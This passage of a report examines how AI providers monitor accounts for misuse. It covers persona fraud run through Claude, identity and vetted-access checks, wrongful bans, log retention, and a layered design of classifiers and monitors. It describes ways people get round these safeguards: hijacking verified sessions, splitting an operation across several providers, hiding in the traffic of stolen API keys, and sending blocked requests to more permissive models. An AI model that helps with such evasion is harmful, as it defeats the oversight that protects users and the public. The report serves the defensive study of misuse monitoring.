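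Fraud can be just as hard to see in a single exchange. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic found that the instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no exchange showed what the apps told their customers. Most of the Claude accounts involved belonged to reseller networks in China, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its general checks on account abuse.

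Microsoft could block the phishing file with the invisible business chart, but could only judge that AI had probably written the code. An AI provider, by contrast, knows that its model wrote something but often doesn't know where the customer sent it.

### Identity checks and vetted access

When the evidence against an account is suggestive but inconclusive, a provider can ask for proof of identity before banning it. Anthropic's systems can do this when they detect signs of resale or use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and they ban accounts that fail the check. The check takes a few minutes, and most customers never face it.

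Determined criminals can get past identity checks. In Anthropic's September report, one group tricked people into completing real identity checks for other online services and then took over the verified sessions. Identity checks also don't show what a customer is doing, which is usually what the provider wants to know. Several of Anthropic's cases involve virologists with genuine jobs and documents.

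*Vetted access* deals more directly with the dual-use problem. For some requests that both attackers and defenders make, Anthropic uses its Cyber Verification Program to let approved defenders continue their work. If one in 50 unknown customers who ask for a certain exploit means harm, but only one in 5,000 approved customers does, the provider can refuse the first group and help the second, even though their requests are identical.

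Anthropic now favours this approach for advanced biology too. In two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins with little interference from Anthropic's biological classifier, which the company had designed to keep novices from making known weapons. These researchers were working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Their intent was not clear from the text, so no classifier threshold could have allowed the good uses and stopped the bad ones.

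Under this approach, an independent researcher or a student in a poor country may struggle to qualify for access. Approved accounts also become worth stealing, and Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through suppliers, outside testers and trusted-access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

### Wrong bans, privacy and accounts without a past

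Anthropic publishes how often its weapons classifiers refuse. Comparable figures for bans are much harder to find. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI has been banning thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of accounts a week for suspected distillation, removing whole networks at once. If 1 per cent of 20,000 bans in a week were mistaken, 200 customers would lose their accounts. The real error rate could be far lower or higher.

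Bans by association are the most likely to hit honest users, who also share payment cards, offices and internet addresses. A reseller's customers may not know that the reseller uses fraudulent accounts. A provider could measure how often it bans honest users by having reviewers examine a random sample of bans without seeing the system's decision. Successful appeals are a less reliable measure, because many honest users give up and some dishonest ones appeal.

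Stolen accounts create a different risk of punishing innocent people. Attackers look for API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a model, in public code and on victims' computers. A French-speaking hacker who targeted political groups in Europe ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the attack traffic with that of the real owners. An owner's long, clean history can hide an attacker, as it does in a hijacked mailbox, but it can also make the attacker's unusual activity easier to spot. If a shop has used its key only to answer customers' questions and someone starts using that key to scan government websites, the provider should warn the shop and replace the key before it considers a ban.

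New accounts pose the first-contact problem again. One account that Anthropic examined was created shortly before use, with a randomly generated email address. Within a few days, it exchanged tens of thousands of messages on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. For one of them, Claude drafted an entire grant application for research on a sensitive family of viruses in about an hour. Anthropic could still link the account to others because its operator logged in through addresses that a banned group had also used. A new account may therefore have links to other accounts, though an attacker who pays for fresh accounts will have few such links. Low usage limits in the first days would slow these operations but would annoy new business customers.

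Privacy rules limit how far back a provider can look. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's cloud service keeps suspicious prompts for 90 days in its standard tier. Some customers negotiate an arrangement in which the provider stores nothing. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but Anthropic says the platform behind the virus research used such a service to hide content. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would miss a pair of accounts that can be linked only after 60 days of weak matches, like the quiet swarm in the section on fake accounts.

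As a compromise, providers can scan text as it passes and store very little of it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that cloud companies could keep logs only when a precise classifier detects a particular kind of misuse. This would record known kinds of misuse but miss almost all new ones, because nobody would have built classifiers for them yet. Providers could also store brief summaries or scores for longer, but even a summary may reveal private details such as a patient's illness.

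### Attackers who use several companies, or none

Banning an account often does not end the operation behind it. The group that served the virologists returned within days of its removal in May 2026, and within weeks its developer was using ordinary subscriptions under new names. The group had also built a system that sent sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of an influence network, but some of the network's X accounts kept posting until journalists at Philstar.com found them.

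OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. The dating-app studio did this deliberately. Claude held the conversations, a second company's model suggested replies for paid human helpers, and a third model made the pictures, so each provider saw only part of the business. Anthropic now shares its findings with other AI companies, which helps once a case has been discovered. Detecting a new case would require companies to compare signals about customers none of them yet suspects, which would raise serious privacy objections.

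Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computers, where no provider can read requests or ban accounts. One Chinese influence operation used locally run models alongside ChatGPT, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials*. Companies that rent out computers could in theory look for suspicious patterns of use, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* argues that misuse would probably not stand out enough. Attacks made with these models have to be caught by the targets' mail filters, network monitors and payment checks.

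### Building the layers

The pieces fit together if each one triggers a response in proportion to the strength of its evidence.

| Layer | What it examines | Response | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Every exchange, as the model writes | Pass suspicious ones to a classifier | On a month of live traffic, for weapons; on labelled agent sessions, for hacking |
| Classifier | The request and reply together | Refuse | By 1,736 hours of attacks, together with the probe |
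| Account summary | Weeks of activity | Send to an analyst | On banned accounts only |
| Clusters and links | Similar prompts, payments, addresses, timing | Review the whole group | Mainly through cases that succeeded |
| Identity check | Accounts with suggestive evidence | Limit use until the customer responds | In use, with little public evidence |
| Vetted access | Customers with a professional need | Allow more dual-use work | In use, with little public evidence |

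For the worst harms, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, a provider can let the classifier refuse without any evidence about the account, because missing a real attempt could kill many people, which is far worse than wrongly denying a scientist an answer. Requests for exploits usually do require evidence about the account, because the request alone is weak evidence of misuse. Before acting, the provider can weigh the account's targets, its behaviour after refusals and its links to banned users.

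*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitor designs by what information the monitor gets, whether it has memory of earlier activity, and whether it judges words or actions. It cites research in which monitors often performed better with less information. An account monitor may therefore work better with a short list of the account's targets, tools and refusals than with all of its conversations.

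The lower four rows of the table need a test like the one for the upper two. A provider could pay a group of testers to pursue harmful goals against practice targets for several weeks, using new accounts, "stolen" keys and several linked identities. Over the same weeks, an equal number of real security workers, biologists and small businesses would use the service for their normal work. The provider would then count how many testers its monitoring catches, how many days that takes, and how many honest customers it flags, limits or bans.
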